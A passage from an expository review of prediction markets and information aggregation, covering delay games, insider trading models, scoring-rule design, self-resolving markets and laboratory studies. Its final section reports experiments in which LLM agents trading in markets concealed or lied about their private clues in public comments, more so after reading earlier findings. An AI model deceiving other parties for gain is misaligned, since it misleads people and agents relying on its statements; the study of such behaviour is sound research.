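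The other firm reasons in the same way, and if both always waited, neither would learn anything. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity invests in the first period with a probability z that makes waiting and investing equally good:

0.1 = 0.9 × z × 0.164.

This gives z = 68%. Chamley's *Notes on Information and Coordination* (2020) describes the condition as a balance between the cost of delay and the value of being able to "undo" an investment after bad news. A firm that waits loses a tenth of its profit, or 0.01, to discounting. There is a 54% chance that it sees no investment, in which case its estimate falls to 67.9% and it avoids an average loss of 0.021 by not investing. The chance to avoid that loss is also worth 0.01 after discounting.

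If neither firm invests in the first period, neither ever will, because a firm with an opportunity then sees only a 67.9% chance that the economy is healthy, and it needs 70% to break even. When both firms have an opportunity, this happens about 10% of the time. Each takes the other's not investing as a bad sign, even though their combined information would make them 94.1% sure that the economy is healthy.

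Each firm expects to earn 0.1, the same as if it could not observe the other. According to the lecture notes, strategic delay eliminates everything the investors could have gained by learning from each other. Chamley shows that two investors can do better if they agree on who moves first. In our example, if firm 1 always invests at once and firm 2 always waits, firm 1 earns 0.1 and firm 2 earns 0.148. Firm 2 gets all of the extra 0.048 from firm 1's investment, so each firm would rather move second.

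The more likely one firm is to invest early, the more the other wants to wait, so the firms' actions are strategic substitutes. This would be true even if their signals were complements.

Firms also have less reason to wait when news takes longer to arrive. If a profit made one period later were worth less than 61% as much as one made now, both firms would invest immediately and reveal everything they know. If it were worth almost as much, each would invest in the first period with a probability of only 61%, and when both have an opportunity, both would hold back 15% of the time. Chamley and Gale prove more generally that when periods are very short, the game ends quickly and investment may collapse, and that this risk disappears as periods get longer.

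Chamley and Gale find that, beyond some point, adding investors changes neither the rate of investment nor the flow of information, because each additional investor just adds to the number who delay. If many early investments were certain to reveal the state, everyone would wait for them, so no one would invest early. With a large number of investors, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse.

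### Forecasters who choose when to speak

In Chamley and Gale's model, others see only whether an investor invests, which reveals little of what she knows. In *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, Gul and Lundholm (1995) study people who choose both an action and when to take it. In their forecasting game, each person knows one number in a sum and wants to predict the sum accurately and soon. People with larger numbers lose more by waiting, so they speak first.

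Suppose two forecasters are predicting the sum of two independent numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster knows one of the numbers. Learning either number reduces the expected squared error by the same amount whether or not the other is known, so if each forecaster were rewarded only for the improvement she made, neither would care who went first. Here, however, each is judged on her whole forecast. The second to speak has heard the first and knows the sum exactly, while the first has to guess the other's number. Both therefore prefer to wait, and how much each loses by delaying determines who speaks first.

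In this game, a forecaster can learn from the other's silence. If she holds 0.8 and the other has said nothing by the time she is due to speak, she can infer that his number is below 0.8. Her best guess for it is 0.4, so she predicts 1.2. In a game with a fixed order, she would have guessed 0.5 and predicted 1.3. If the other forecaster holds 0.3, he then predicts 1.1 in either game.

Choosing when to speak thus brings the two forecasts closer together. By our calculation, their average squared difference is 0.083 with a fixed order and 0.042 when the holder of the larger number speaks first. Gul and Lundholm show that this clustering occurs even though people use information efficiently, although an observer might think that the second forecaster had copied the first and ignored his own information. For many kinds of delay cost, the person with the most extreme information speaks first,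 when that information helps the others most.

The investment game wastes more information than forecasting does because, when an investor holds back, the others cannot tell whether she has no opportunity or is only waiting. When a forecaster announces a number, the others learn exactly what she knows, and they also learn something from how long she stays silent beforehand.

### When prices include the news

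In Chamley and Gale's model, investing costs 0.7 however much good news has arrived, whereas the price of a share rises after good news. Kendall (2016), in *The Time Cost of Information in Financial Markets*, points out that public information helps people considering a common investment opportunity but costs traders money when prices already include it. A trader in shares, like one in a market scoring rule, profits only from what she knows beyond the public information.

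In Kendall's model, a share will turn out to be worth 1 or 0. A trader can do quick research and trade now, or do better research and trade in the next period. She buys or sells one share through a market maker, a dealer who sets the price at the share's expected value given what is public. If the price is p and her signal is right with probability q, her expected profit, ignoring the dealer's margin, is

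2p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

The factor p(1 − p) measures the public's uncertainty about the share. Better research raises q, but any news that arrives in the meantime lowers p(1 − p) on average.

Suppose quick research is right 70% of the time and longer research 80% of the time. A public report, also right 80% of the time, may come out between the two periods. All errors are independent.

| Price now | Trade now | Wait, no report | Wait, report comes out |
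|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.192 |
| 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.108 | 0.090 |

Better research gives the trader a better signal and raises her profit by half, so she should always wait for it if there is no report. If there is a report, waiting is more profitable only when the report removes less than a third of the public's uncertainty. At a price of 0.50, where the share's value is most uncertain, the report removes 36%, so she should trade at once. At 0.90, where the public is already fairly sure, it removes 17%, so she should wait.

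Kendall then replaces the report with a second trader, whose trade moves the price. Traders again do the least research when uncertainty is greatest, although better research would then do the most to make prices accurate in the long run. If research cost money instead of time, they would do the most research when uncertainty is greatest. In our example, without a report, the better signal is worth an extra 0.10 at a price of 0.50 and an extra 0.036 at 0.90, so a trader would pay 0.05 for it only in the more uncertain case.

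These results apply when informed traders are rare enough that the dealer's margin is small. If informed traders were common and always rushed, the dealer would widen his margin in the first period, and an informed trader could gain by waiting until the second and pretending to be uninformed. Kendall's simulations suggest that the share of informed traders can be large before this matters.

*Rational and Heuristic Driven Trading Panics in an Experimental Asset Market* (2016) contains a related model in which every trader starts with a weak signal and gets better information by waiting. It gives one condition under which everyone trades in the first period, a "rational panic", and another under which everyone waits until the last. The outcome depends mainly on how much a trader's information will improve. But waiting also costs more when other traders have better information, because their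 trades move the price more.

### From a race to a waiting game

Most theories of how informed traders time their orders build on a 1985 model by Albert Kyle. In it, an insider knows what a share is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at the share's expected value given that total. The insider can therefore hide her orders among the others. A large order would move the price against her, so she trades a little at a time and reveals her information gradually.

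An insider's reward differs from that of a trader under a market scoring rule. If nobody else had information, that trader would earn the same no matter when she spoke. But competition among several insiders fits the pattern of substitutes and complements.

*Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, 1992) models several insiders who have the same information. Each knows that the others' orders will soon move the price to the true value, so each trades heavily and immediately. With one round of trading, a single insider's orders remove half of the market's uncertainty about the share's value, and the orders of two insiders remove two-thirds. With many rounds, competing insiders reveal almost all of their information in the first few. Identical signals are the extreme case of substitutes, so the rule predicts that insiders will rush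 to trade.

In *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, Foster and Viswanathan (1996) consider insiders with different but correlated estimates of a share's value. If the correlation is positive but not too strong, the insiders first race to trade on the information they have in common. Their remaining private information then becomes negatively correlated, and each waits for the others to trade.

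To calculate the change for two insiders, suppose each one's estimate has a variance of 1 and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, because both measure the same value with independent errors. The sum of the estimates has a variance of 3 and contains everything the insiders jointly know about the share. As they trade, the market maker learns about this sum from their combined orders, but nothing about the difference between the estimates. The last two columns of the table show how much the variance of the sum falls when someone who knows only the public information learns one insider's estimate, and then the other's.

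| Variance of the sum given past trades | Correlation of the two estimates given past trades | First estimate removes | Second estimate removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

At the start, the estimates are substitutes under squared error. They become complements once the market has removed more than two-thirds of the variance. When the market is fairly sure of the sum, an insider whose estimate is higher than the market would guess can infer that the other's is probably lower. She expects the other insider to sell and push the price down, so she would rather buy afterwards. The other insider would likewise rather sell after her buying has pushed the price up.

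People with conditionally independent signals did not wait in this way under a market scoring rule with the log score, where each person's reports were public. Here the market maker sees only the total of the orders. Anonymous trading can turn substitutes into complements because, once people know something about the total, a higher estimate from one insider implies a lower one from the other, even for someone who knows the share's true value.

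This waiting can leave prices less accurate than they would be without competition. Back, Cao and Willard (2000), in *Imperfect Competition among Informed Traders*, solve a version of the model with continuous trading and imperfectly correlated signals. They find that, from some date onwards, prices would be more accurate if a single insider held all the information. Competition speeds up early trading but leaves a relatively large amount of private information unrevealed near the end.

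If the signals are identical, there is no difference between them to hide, so the race never turns into a waiting game. Back and colleagues prove that with continuous trading and identical signals there is no linear equilibrium, as Holden and Subrahmanyam had conjectured. (In a linear equilibrium, each insider trades in proportion to how far the price is from her estimate.)

### When sharing brings a useful reply

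People with complementary information sometimes share it instead of holding back. In *Conversations among Competitors* (2008), Jeremy Stein explains why rivals may exchange ideas honestly. In his model, two competitors take turns developing an idea, and each can make the next improvement only if the other has shared the last one. Sharing an idea gives away an advantage, but the competitor may return a better idea.

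For example, two firms might compete for a fraction θ of their customers and have the rest to themselves. Each improvement is worth 1 per customer, but a firm profits from it among contested customers only if its competitor lacks it. When one firm shares an improvement, the other finds a further one with probability p and shares it in turn. The exchange ends when a firm has nothing to add.

A firm that keeps its latest improvement secret earns an extra θ from contested customers. If it shares, it gives this up but expects p/(1 − p) further improvements, each worth 1 − θ. Sharing is better if

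(1 − θ) × p/(1 − p) > θ,

which simplifies to p > θ. If the firms compete for 40% of their customers and a reply is 60% likely, sharing is worth 0.9 and secrecy 0.4. If a reply is only 30% likely, sharing is worth 0.26, so the firm keeps quiet.

In the three-trade market, Alice held back a complementary signal because Bob already had his own and would report it anyway. In Stein's conversation, the competitor has no next idea until he hears the last one, so a firm that waits learns nothing. Stein also finds that undeveloped ideas may spread far through networks of competitors, while more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups.

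The incentive to share also requires that neither firm knows when the ideas will run out. If both knew which improvement would be the last, the firm that found it would keep it. The other firm would then expect nothing in return for sharing the improvement before it, so it would keep that one too. By the same reasoning, neither firm would share even the first.

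## Changing the reward so that people report early

An organiser can discourage waiting by changing what she pays people for, even though she usually cannot change what they know. Under a market scoring rule, the most direct way is to pay less for later trades.

### Discounting later trades

Chen and colleagues propose multiplying the profit or loss on the i-th trade by δ^(i−1), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Within a single trade, the discount scales every possible profit and loss equally, so a trader with no later turn still does best to report her true belief. If signals are conditionally independent, reporting honestly right away remains the only equilibrium, because the discount makes waiting even less attractive.

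The discount also makes the organiser pay partly for the accuracy of intermediate forecasts. Her total payment would otherwise depend only on the first and last forecasts, but with the discount it is a weighted average of how much each successive forecast improved on the opening one. Her largest possible loss is therefore no greater than before.

In the two-coin market, Alice earned 0.311 bits by reporting at once and 0.500 by waiting for the third trade. Reporting at once is therefore better than waiting if the third trade counts for less than 62% as much as the first, which happens when δ is below 0.79.

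Alice could also bluff instead of staying silent. The log score gives an infinite reward for correcting a false forecast of 100%, and that reward is still infinite after any discount, so no discount makes complete honesty an equilibrium here. A discount does make bluffing rarer. Suppose again that Alice must either be truthful or act as if she had heads. Without a discount, she bluffs one time in three when she holds tails. By our calculation, this falls to one time in 15 if the third trade counts for half, and one in 255 if it counts for a quarter.

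Discounting works better when no signal leads to certainty. In the committee market, Alice lost 0.489 bits on her first trade by lying and gained 0.634 bits on her last, so lying no longer benefits her once the last trade counts for less than 77% as much as the first.

### How quickly a discounted market converges

Chen and colleagues also prove that discounting makes the forecast converge to the pooled belief. They consider two traders who alternate indefinitely, with independent signals and the log score. Their complementarity coefficient compares what the signals add separately with what they add together:

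C = [V(A) + V(B) − 2V(none)] / [V(A,B) − V(none)].

C is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. It is 2 for two copies of a signal, 1.21 for the two instrument readings, 0.77 for the two coins and 0 for fair XOR bits.

Let Dₙ be the information deficit after n trades, the average divergence between the pooled belief and the current forecast. At the start, D₀ is the value of both signals together, and each trade's expected profit before discounting is the amount by which it lowers the deficit. Suppose the discount applies after every two trades. Each trader can secure at least the stand-alone value of her signal by being honest on her first turn, so the two together must expect at least C × D₀. The first two trades pay D₀ − D₂, and all later trades together pay at most δD₂. Therefore

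C × D₀ ≤ D₀ − D₂ + δD₂, which gives D₂ ≤ D₀(1 − C)/(1 − δ).

For the coins, with δ = 0.5, the deficit falls from 0.811 bits to at most 0.377 after two trades. If δ is close to 1, two trades are too few for a useful bound, so Chen and colleagues apply the same argument to a longer block of trades. They then repeat it for the information that remains, which gives a bound that shrinks exponentially:

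Dₙ ≤ D₀ × δ^(cn), where c = −log(1 + Ĉ) / (4 log Ĉ).

Here Ĉ is the lowest complementarity coefficient that can arise as the traders reveal information. We calculate that it is about 0.76 for the coins. The argument then shows that the deficit at least halves every two trades if δ = 0.5, and about every twelve trades if δ = 0.9.

The bound excludes signals such as fair XOR bits, for which C is 0 and even honest traders may leave the forecast unchanged. Discounting also reduces the reward for information that people learn late. With a discount factor of 0.79 per trade, the tenth trade counts only 12% as much as the first, so someone who could do useful research at that stage has little reason to do it.

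### A rising price in parimutuel betting

In parimutuel betting, common at racetracks, everyone who backed the winner shares the pool in proportion to their bets. An early bet gets the same final odds as a late one, but it may reveal what the bettor knows. *The Timing of Bets and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) shows that small bettors with private information have an incentive to wait until the last minute. In the experiments reported in *Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (2003), bluffing and waiting kept the odds from reflecting everything the participants knew.

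Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007), in *The design of improved parimutuel-type information aggregation mechanisms*, tested two rule changes, one of which raised the price of a ticket as betting went on, so that waiting cost more. The changes improved the aggregation of information by removing both strategic disinformation and misleading bets made while the market was out of equilibrium. Chen and colleagues treat the rising price as a form of discounting and report that it promoted early trades. They add that a market scoring rule, unlike parimutuel betting, has a subsidy, so the experiment could not establish that discounting would help there too.

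### Choosing the scoring rule

An alternative to penalising delay is to look for a scoring rule that makes the signals substitutes. Chen and Waggoner recommend a G that curves most near the prior and gradually flattens further away, so that the first signal provides most of the value.

Anunrojwong turns this search into a linear program. The unknowns are the values of G at each belief the signals can lead to. They must satisfy three sets of conditions, all of them linear inequalities:

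- Each signal adds no more when someone already has others.
- G is convex.
- G is strictly below zero at some belief, with G equal to zero when the outcome is certain. This excludes a flat G, under which all signals are worthless.

Standard software either finds values that meet these conditions or proves that there are none.

In the two-coin market, let h = −G measure uncertainty, with h = 0 at certainty, h = 1 at the prior of 25%, and h = u at 50%. Seeing one coin raises the belief to 50% half the time and rules out the event otherwise, so the average remaining uncertainty is u/2. The first coin removes 1 − u/2 and the second removes u/2, so the coins are substitutes if u is at most 1. Because G is convex, h at 50% must be at least as high as the straight line between its values at 25% and 100%, so u must be at least 2/3. Any u between 2/3 and 1 is therefore compatible with a convex G and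 makes the coins substitutes.

| Scoring rule | u | First coin removes | Second coin removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1.23 | 38% | 62% |
| Quadratic | 1.33 | 33% | 67% |
| G(p) = p ln p − ½p(ln p)² | 0.80 | 60% | 40% |

The program compares only whole signals, so under its solution Alice might still gain by revealing part of hers. The rule in the last row removes this incentive too. If the others think that Alice holds heads with probability x, Bob expects to earn 0.467x − 0.347x ln x. This is concave in x, so Alice minimizes his expected earnings by fully revealing her coin. The rule also limits her gain from lying. If she claimed heads when she held tails, she would lose 0.85 on the first trade and recover only 0.50 on average from correcting Bob.

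Anunrojwong proves that a suitable G exists when the event is that all the bits are 1, for any number of independent bits with the same probability of being 1. But for five bits that are each 1 with probability 1/3, the event can depend on the number of 1s in 64 ways, and the thesis lists only ten for which the program finds a solution. The list omits the case where all five bits must be 1, which the proof covers, and its opposite, so the number should be at least twelve.

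For XOR bits, which are complements in every decision, the program has no solution. Suppose each of two bits is 1 with probability 40%. The prior probability that their XOR is 1 is then 48%, and seeing one bit moves it to 60% or 40%. If the uncertainty at 48% is scaled to 1, convexity requires it to be at least 0.77 at 60% and 0.83 at 40%. On average, at least 81% of the uncertainty therefore remains after the first bit, and the second bit removes all of it. A flat G would technically make the bits substitutes, but it would pay nothing for either.

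To design a rule this way, an organiser must know how the signals relate to each other and to the event. If the signals differ, the number of possible beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of signals. The program stays manageable if the signals are interchangeable and are either conditionally independent, or independent with an event that depends on each of them in the same way. Its solution is a list of numbers that would be hard to explain to traders, so Anunrojwong suggests limiting the search to weighted combinations of a few familiar scores.

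### One report each

An organiser can also limit each person to one report. Nobody can then mislead others and profit from it in a later report, so honesty is each person's best choice whatever the signals are.

Chen and Waggoner point out that someone who must report truthfully may still want to report late, as the holders of the two coins would. So if people can report only once but choose when, they will delay like the forum users with complementary answers, who all waited for the last round.

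The organiser can assign the slots instead. If she assigns the two coin holders' slots at random, each expects 0.406 bits, and the forecast contains both signals after two trades. She must then prevent people from trading under a second name, since someone with two accounts could play Alice's part in the three-trade market. She also loses whatever people learn after they report.

### When nobody can check the outcome

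All these remedies need an outcome to score forecasts against, but questions such as whether a policy caused a fall in unemployment may never have one. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last trader's forecast instead.

Each trader reports once. After every report, the market closes with a small probability α. The last k traders get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid by how much they improved the forecast, as judged by the final forecast r. A trader who moves the forecast from q to q′ receives

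r log(q′/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − q′)/(1 − q)).

A participant who moves the forecast from 50% to 80% earns 0.56 bits if the final forecast is 94.1%. Because the closing time is random, participants don't know when they report whether their forecast will be the final one.

If everyone is honest, a trader expects the final forecast to equal her own belief on average, just as posteriors average to the prior. But her report also influences the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the forecast starts at 50% and a trader's signal leads her to believe either 49% or 99%. If she believes 49%, she earns almost nothing by reporting it. If she instead claims 99% and the last trader knows little more, the final forecast is also about 99% and she earns a large reward.

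Later signals can cancel the effect of the lie. Suppose the last trader also has the results of several instruments, each right 80% of the time with independent errors. We can calculate what the trader who believes 49% expects to earn by claiming 99%.

| Later readings | Average final forecast | Payment for the lie, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.23 |
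| 4 | 82% | −0.23 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium if k is large enough and signals are conditionally independent. They also assume a common prior, distinguishability, and limits on how weak or strong any signal can be. If each trader's signal is right 80% of the time, their formula gives k = 6. An organiser who wants about 20 scored traders would set α to 1/26, and each trader would have a 79% chance of being scored instead of paid the flat fee.

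Without conditional independence, later reports may not expose a lie. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of the two coins and Bob reports last. If Alice holds heads, she earns 0.208 bits on average by reporting honestly. If she claims tails, Bob believes the event is impossible, so the final forecast is 0% and she earns 0.415 bits. In an ordinary market, she would risk an unlimited loss with this lie if both coins were heads. Here nobody checks the outcome, and adding traders with other coins would not help because none of them has seen hers. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a subtler failure, in which signals are independent only once people's effort and expertise are also known.

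Even with suitable signals, honesty is not the only equilibrium, because everyone might instead repeat the same forecast whatever they know. The payment rule makes this unattractive, since nobody improves on the previous forecast and so everyone who is scored earns zero.

Later work has questioned the other assumptions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) considers a population split between two priors. If the last trader comes from one group, she may ignore the other group's reports and return to her own group's prior. Traders would then be paid partly for guessing which group she belongs to. The same work points out that k is hard to set in a market that anyone can join. A LessWrong post, also titled *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets*, warns about simpler designs that pay everyone according to the market price at some moment. A manipulator can push that price in any direction, and without a true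 outcome, other traders have no reliable reward for pushing it back.

There is little evidence from practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on scientific replications that the organisers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The participants expected ordinary settlement when they traded, so we can learn little from their accuracy about how people behave when they know no outcome will be checked. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

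Two proposals try other ways to settle such questions. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) addresses scientific questions where nobody knows how the experts' information overlaps. It modifies a prediction market so that gains and losses depend only on the information the experts provide. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders can submit evidence as well as beliefs, and the evidence settles the market. This lets a trader reveal a fact that her probability alone would not show, such as one of two XOR bits, but she can also leave out evidence that would hurt her position.

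## Experiments with human and AI traders

When a market's final forecast leaves out something a trader knew, she may have held it back, or the others may have failed to infer it from her trades. The two-coin market, for example, opens at 25%. If Alice has seen tails, she knows the event is impossible, so she is withholding if she leaves the forecast at 25%. In another case, Alice has seen heads and honestly reports 50%, and Bob, who has also seen heads, leaves the forecast there on his only trade. He gains nothing by hiding his coin because he has no later trade, so either he failed to infer what Alice saw or he suspects her of bluffing.

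An experimenter who sees only the final forecast can't tell these cases apart, but two other kinds of evidence help. Traders who withhold for profit should wait longer when their clues are complements than when they are substitutes. A trader also can't profit by withholding on the last turn, so a mistake on that turn must have another cause.

### Overlapping and complementary clues in the laboratory

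Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran the most direct test of the theory, using laboratory markets with a market scoring rule. As Gao and colleagues describe the design, some participants had conditionally independent signals, which are substitutes under the log score, and others had unconditionally independent signals, which are complements. Some markets had a fixed trading order that everyone knew, and others left the order open.

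With a fixed order, the markets pooled information more slowly when it was complementary, and participants delayed their trades more. The theory predicts both. Participants with complementary information did not bluff more, although Jian and Sami had expected them to.

The evidence on bluffing is inconsistent. Jian's doctoral thesis, *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Systems*, reports from joint work with Sami that traders bluffed more with complements. Jian and Sami withdrew that finding in the published article. The article's version fits later theory better, since traders delay but don't bluff in the equilibrium that Gao and colleagues published a year later for independent signals.

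The slower pooling is weak evidence that traders withheld information, because complementary clues are also harder to use. Someone with a noisy instrument reading can treat the current forecast as her prior and update it, but someone who has seen one of two coins must infer the other coin from the forecast. The delayed trades are better evidence, because a trader who can't interpret other people's trades gains nothing by waiting for them. However, she might also hesitate because she doesn't know what to do with her clue.

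When the order was not fixed, the theory's predictions failed and the markets were less accurate. If hesitation alone had caused the delays, they would probably have appeared here too, so their absence is some evidence for the strategic explanation.

It is less clear why the predictions failed. One possible reason is that traders who are unsure of getting another turn have less to gain by waiting. But Gao and colleagues' results suggest that fully rational traders would still delay if they could choose when to trade. Gao and colleagues see the experiment as a sign that behaviour depends critically on whether people reason about what others know, and a fixed order may prompt that reasoning.

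Jian and Sami also compared trading by stating a probability directly with trading by buying or selling securities. They found no significant difference in performance.

### Other reasons for a wrong price

Few other experiments both vary whether clues are complements or substitutes and measure timing. The parimutuel experiment by Axelrod and colleagues, for instance, varied the cost of waiting but not the clues.

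In a 1988 experiment, Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder gave traders complementary clues about which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. If the state was Z, half the traders learned "not X" and the other half "not Y". When the three states are equally likely, whichever clue a trader learns first provides 0.585 bits of information by our calculation, and the other then provides 1 bit. Plott and Sunder found that prices could come to reflect both clues, but a direct replication, *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, did not reproduce this result. Every trader had the same kind of clue, so there is no group with overlapping clues to compare, and the failure to replicate could come from traders withholding information or from poor inference.

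A market's failure to pool information could also come from traders' attitudes to risk and uncertainty. In a laboratory prediction market, Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis confirmed their theory that this can happen even with separable securities when traders dislike unknown odds. It can happen even if those traders understand everyone's clues and don't plan to mislead anyone.

### Four puzzles for AI traders

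In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had large language models trade in 4,076 prediction markets. Each market had three agents and used the log score. The agents always traded in the same order, for three, six or nine rounds, so each had one, two or three turns. The trading program showed them how far various trades would move the price, so they didn't have to calculate this themselves.

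The agents had to predict whether a company's profits would exceed a million. Three independent clues about its sales in countries A, B and C together determined the answer, and each clue was equally likely to be yes or no. Galanis used four rules of increasing difficulty to link the clues to the answer, and fixed the clues' true values for each rule.

| Puzzle | The answer is yes if | True clues (A, B, C) | Honest forecasts on the first three trades | Last trader's forecast from her own clues alone |
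|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two clues are yes | yes, yes, yes | 75%, 100%, 100% | 75% |
| Medium | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0% |
| Hard | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 25%, 50%, 100% | 25% |
| Very Hard | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% |

We added the last column, which shows what the final forecast would be if the third trader ignored the other trades. In the first three puzzles, each trader knows one clue. In the Very Hard puzzle, trader 1 knows B and C, trader 2 knows A and C, and trader 3 knows A and B.

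In the Very Hard puzzle, Trader 1 sees yes for B and C. The answer then depends on A, so she moves the price to 50%. If B and C had both been no, she would have moved it to 0%, so everyone can rule that out. Trader 2 sees yes for A and C and leaves the price at 50%. If he had seen yes for A and no for C, he would have known that B was yes and moved the price to 100%. Trader 3 sees yes for A and B, and has to infer from Trader 2's decision to leave the price unchanged that C is also yes. She can then move the price to 0%.

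This is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see everyone's face but their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seems to have recognised it in the market.

### Which puzzles the markets solved

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and two small open-weight models. The models formed twelve teams. Eight teams had three copies of one model, and four combined different models. The median probability on the right answer was almost 100% in the Easy and Medium puzzles, 73% in the Hard one and 50% in the Very Hard one.

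Another 576 markets followed in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then frontier models. The table shows how many markets ended within 10 percentage points of the truth.

| Puzzle | Four most capable teams, January | Frontier teams, April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score on the Medium puzzle is weak evidence that traders learn from each other, because the last trader's own clue is no, which settles the answer. In the Easy puzzle, no single clue justifies more than 75%, so if a team gets close to 100%, someone on it has probably learned from another trader's trade.

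On the Very Hard puzzle, better models mainly avoided confident errors. Across all the January teams, 30.3% of markets ended within 10 points of the wrong answer and 37.6% ended between 40% and 60%. For the frontier teams, the figures were 10.4% and 66.0%. An agent that understood its own clues but learned nothing from the other trades would choose a price of 50%.

It might also choose a price near 50% because it doubts the others' reasoning. Suppose trader 3 thinks that trader 2 would have missed the inference half the time if he had seen a no for C. His unchanged price is then weaker evidence that C is yes, and we calculate that her best forecast is 33%, not 0%. If she thinks he would always have missed it, her best forecast is 50%. We cannot tell from the final price alone whether an agent failed to make the inference or made it but did not trust it.

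Another difficulty is that, with fixed clues, a biased agent can look skilled. Teams of less capable models drifted towards 75% in both the Hard and the Very Hard puzzles, although the answer was yes in the Hard puzzle and no in the Very Hard one. Galanis attributes their apparent success on the Hard puzzle to noisy trading.

Galanis measures accuracy by the log error, which is the log score with its sign reversed. With the natural logarithms used here, a forecast of 50% has an error of 0.69. In the January markets, each extra point of a team's average score on a general capability index, which ranged from 7 to 46, lowered the mean error by 0.22 but hardly changed the median. The mean depends heavily on a few markets whose forecasts put almost all the probability on the wrong answer, and more capable teams had fewer of these.

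People find such puzzles difficult too. Galanis cites a 2001 experiment by Roberto Weber in which almost everyone solved the simplest dirty-faces problem, but far fewer solved versions that took more steps. In a 2015 study by Terri Kneeland, 93% of participants behaved rationally, but only 22% reasoned to the fourth level, which involves beliefs about others' beliefs about others' rationality. In 664 experimental markets with human traders that Page and Siemroth analysed in 2021, prices included almost all the public information but less than half of the private information.

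### Whether the AI traders withheld information

By our calculation, the clues in all four puzzles are complements at first under the log score. In the Easy puzzle, the three clues are worth 0.189, 0.311 and 0.500 bits in the order they arrive. The Medium and Hard puzzles use the three-coin event from the earlier section on many traders, where each coin was worth more than the one before. In the Very Hard puzzle, the first trader's pair of clues is worth 0.204 bits and the second trader's pair is worth 0.750. The third trader's pair adds nothing, because any two traders together hold all three clues.

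A trader who plans ahead should therefore want others to reveal their clues first. If the theorem on delay carries over to the first three puzzles, the third trader in a six-round market should reveal nothing until the last trade. Yet in the Easy and Medium puzzles, prices in the most capable teams' markets closely followed the path for traders who reveal everything immediately. These agents seem to have given up the profit from waiting. Galanis included no markets with substitutes, so we can't tell whether AI agents would trade earlier when their clues overlap.

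The three-round markets give the clearest evidence about why prices were wrong. Each agent traded only once, so it could not profit later from misleading the others. These markets were not significantly more accurate than the longer ones, so strategic withholding is probably not the main cause of the failures. Other possible causes are poor inference, justified doubt about the other agents, and trading errors.

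Galanis also told some agents to maximise their profit over all rounds and to consider how their trades would affect others' beliefs, and told the rest to consider only the current round. The instruction had no significant effect on accuracy. This result alone is weak evidence about withholding, because the securities are separable, so rational traders should eventually reach the right price whether or not they delay. The test could also have missed a small effect, since it could reliably detect only changes of about 1.1 or more in the mean log error, which averaged 5.2.

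Allowing public comments made no significant difference either, and this test could have detected a change of 0.83. If all the agents had stated their clues honestly in their comments and believed each other, they would have solved every puzzle. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's clue, avoided it or lied about it. Agents concealed more in the three harder puzzles than in the Easy one, but telling them to think ahead did not change how much they concealed.

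Their private explanations averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. Galanis treats the gap as a sign of hoarding, but an agent with nothing to hide might also write more in a private explanation than in a public comment.

In a second wave of 1,728 markets, agents first read a summary of findings about what mattered in the January markets, including that comments had no effect on accuracy. The agents' forecasts did not improve, but they concealed their clues more often.

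Agents were most likely to reveal their clues in honest comments in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible lengths of a market. They did so in round 6 even when they knew the market would last nine rounds, so the agent speaking still had another trade to make. An agent reasoning backwards from the end would have no reason to reveal its clue then. The third trader always acted in those rounds, so the pattern may reflect its position rather than the round numbers, but neither explanation involves agents planning around their own last turn.

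Galanis also counts it against the agents that the first and second traders did not become noticeably more open on their own last turns, when honesty would not have reduced their profits. This is weaker evidence because honesty would not have increased their profits either, so a profit-maximizing agent had no reason to reveal more.
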